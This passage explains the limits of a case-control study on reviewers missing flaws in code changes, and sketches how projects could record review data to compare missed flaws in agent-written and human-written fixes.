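This is a case-control study, which starts from known outcomes and looks back for differences. Every change in it contained a flaw, so a high miss rate can't simply come from worse submissions. The study can show, for example, whether reviewers miss more flaws in large changes than in small ones, but it can't give the false-acceptance rate, because the researchers decide how many caught and missed flaws to include. It also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

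To do the same for agents' fixes, projects would have to record which version each reviewer approved, whether the reviewer was a person or an agent, and which problems the reviewer already knew about. Researchers could then separate faults that reviewers missed from faults they had pointed out and expected someone to fix. They could then compare wrong agent fixes with wrong human fixes of similar size and difficulty to see which kind reviewers miss more often.
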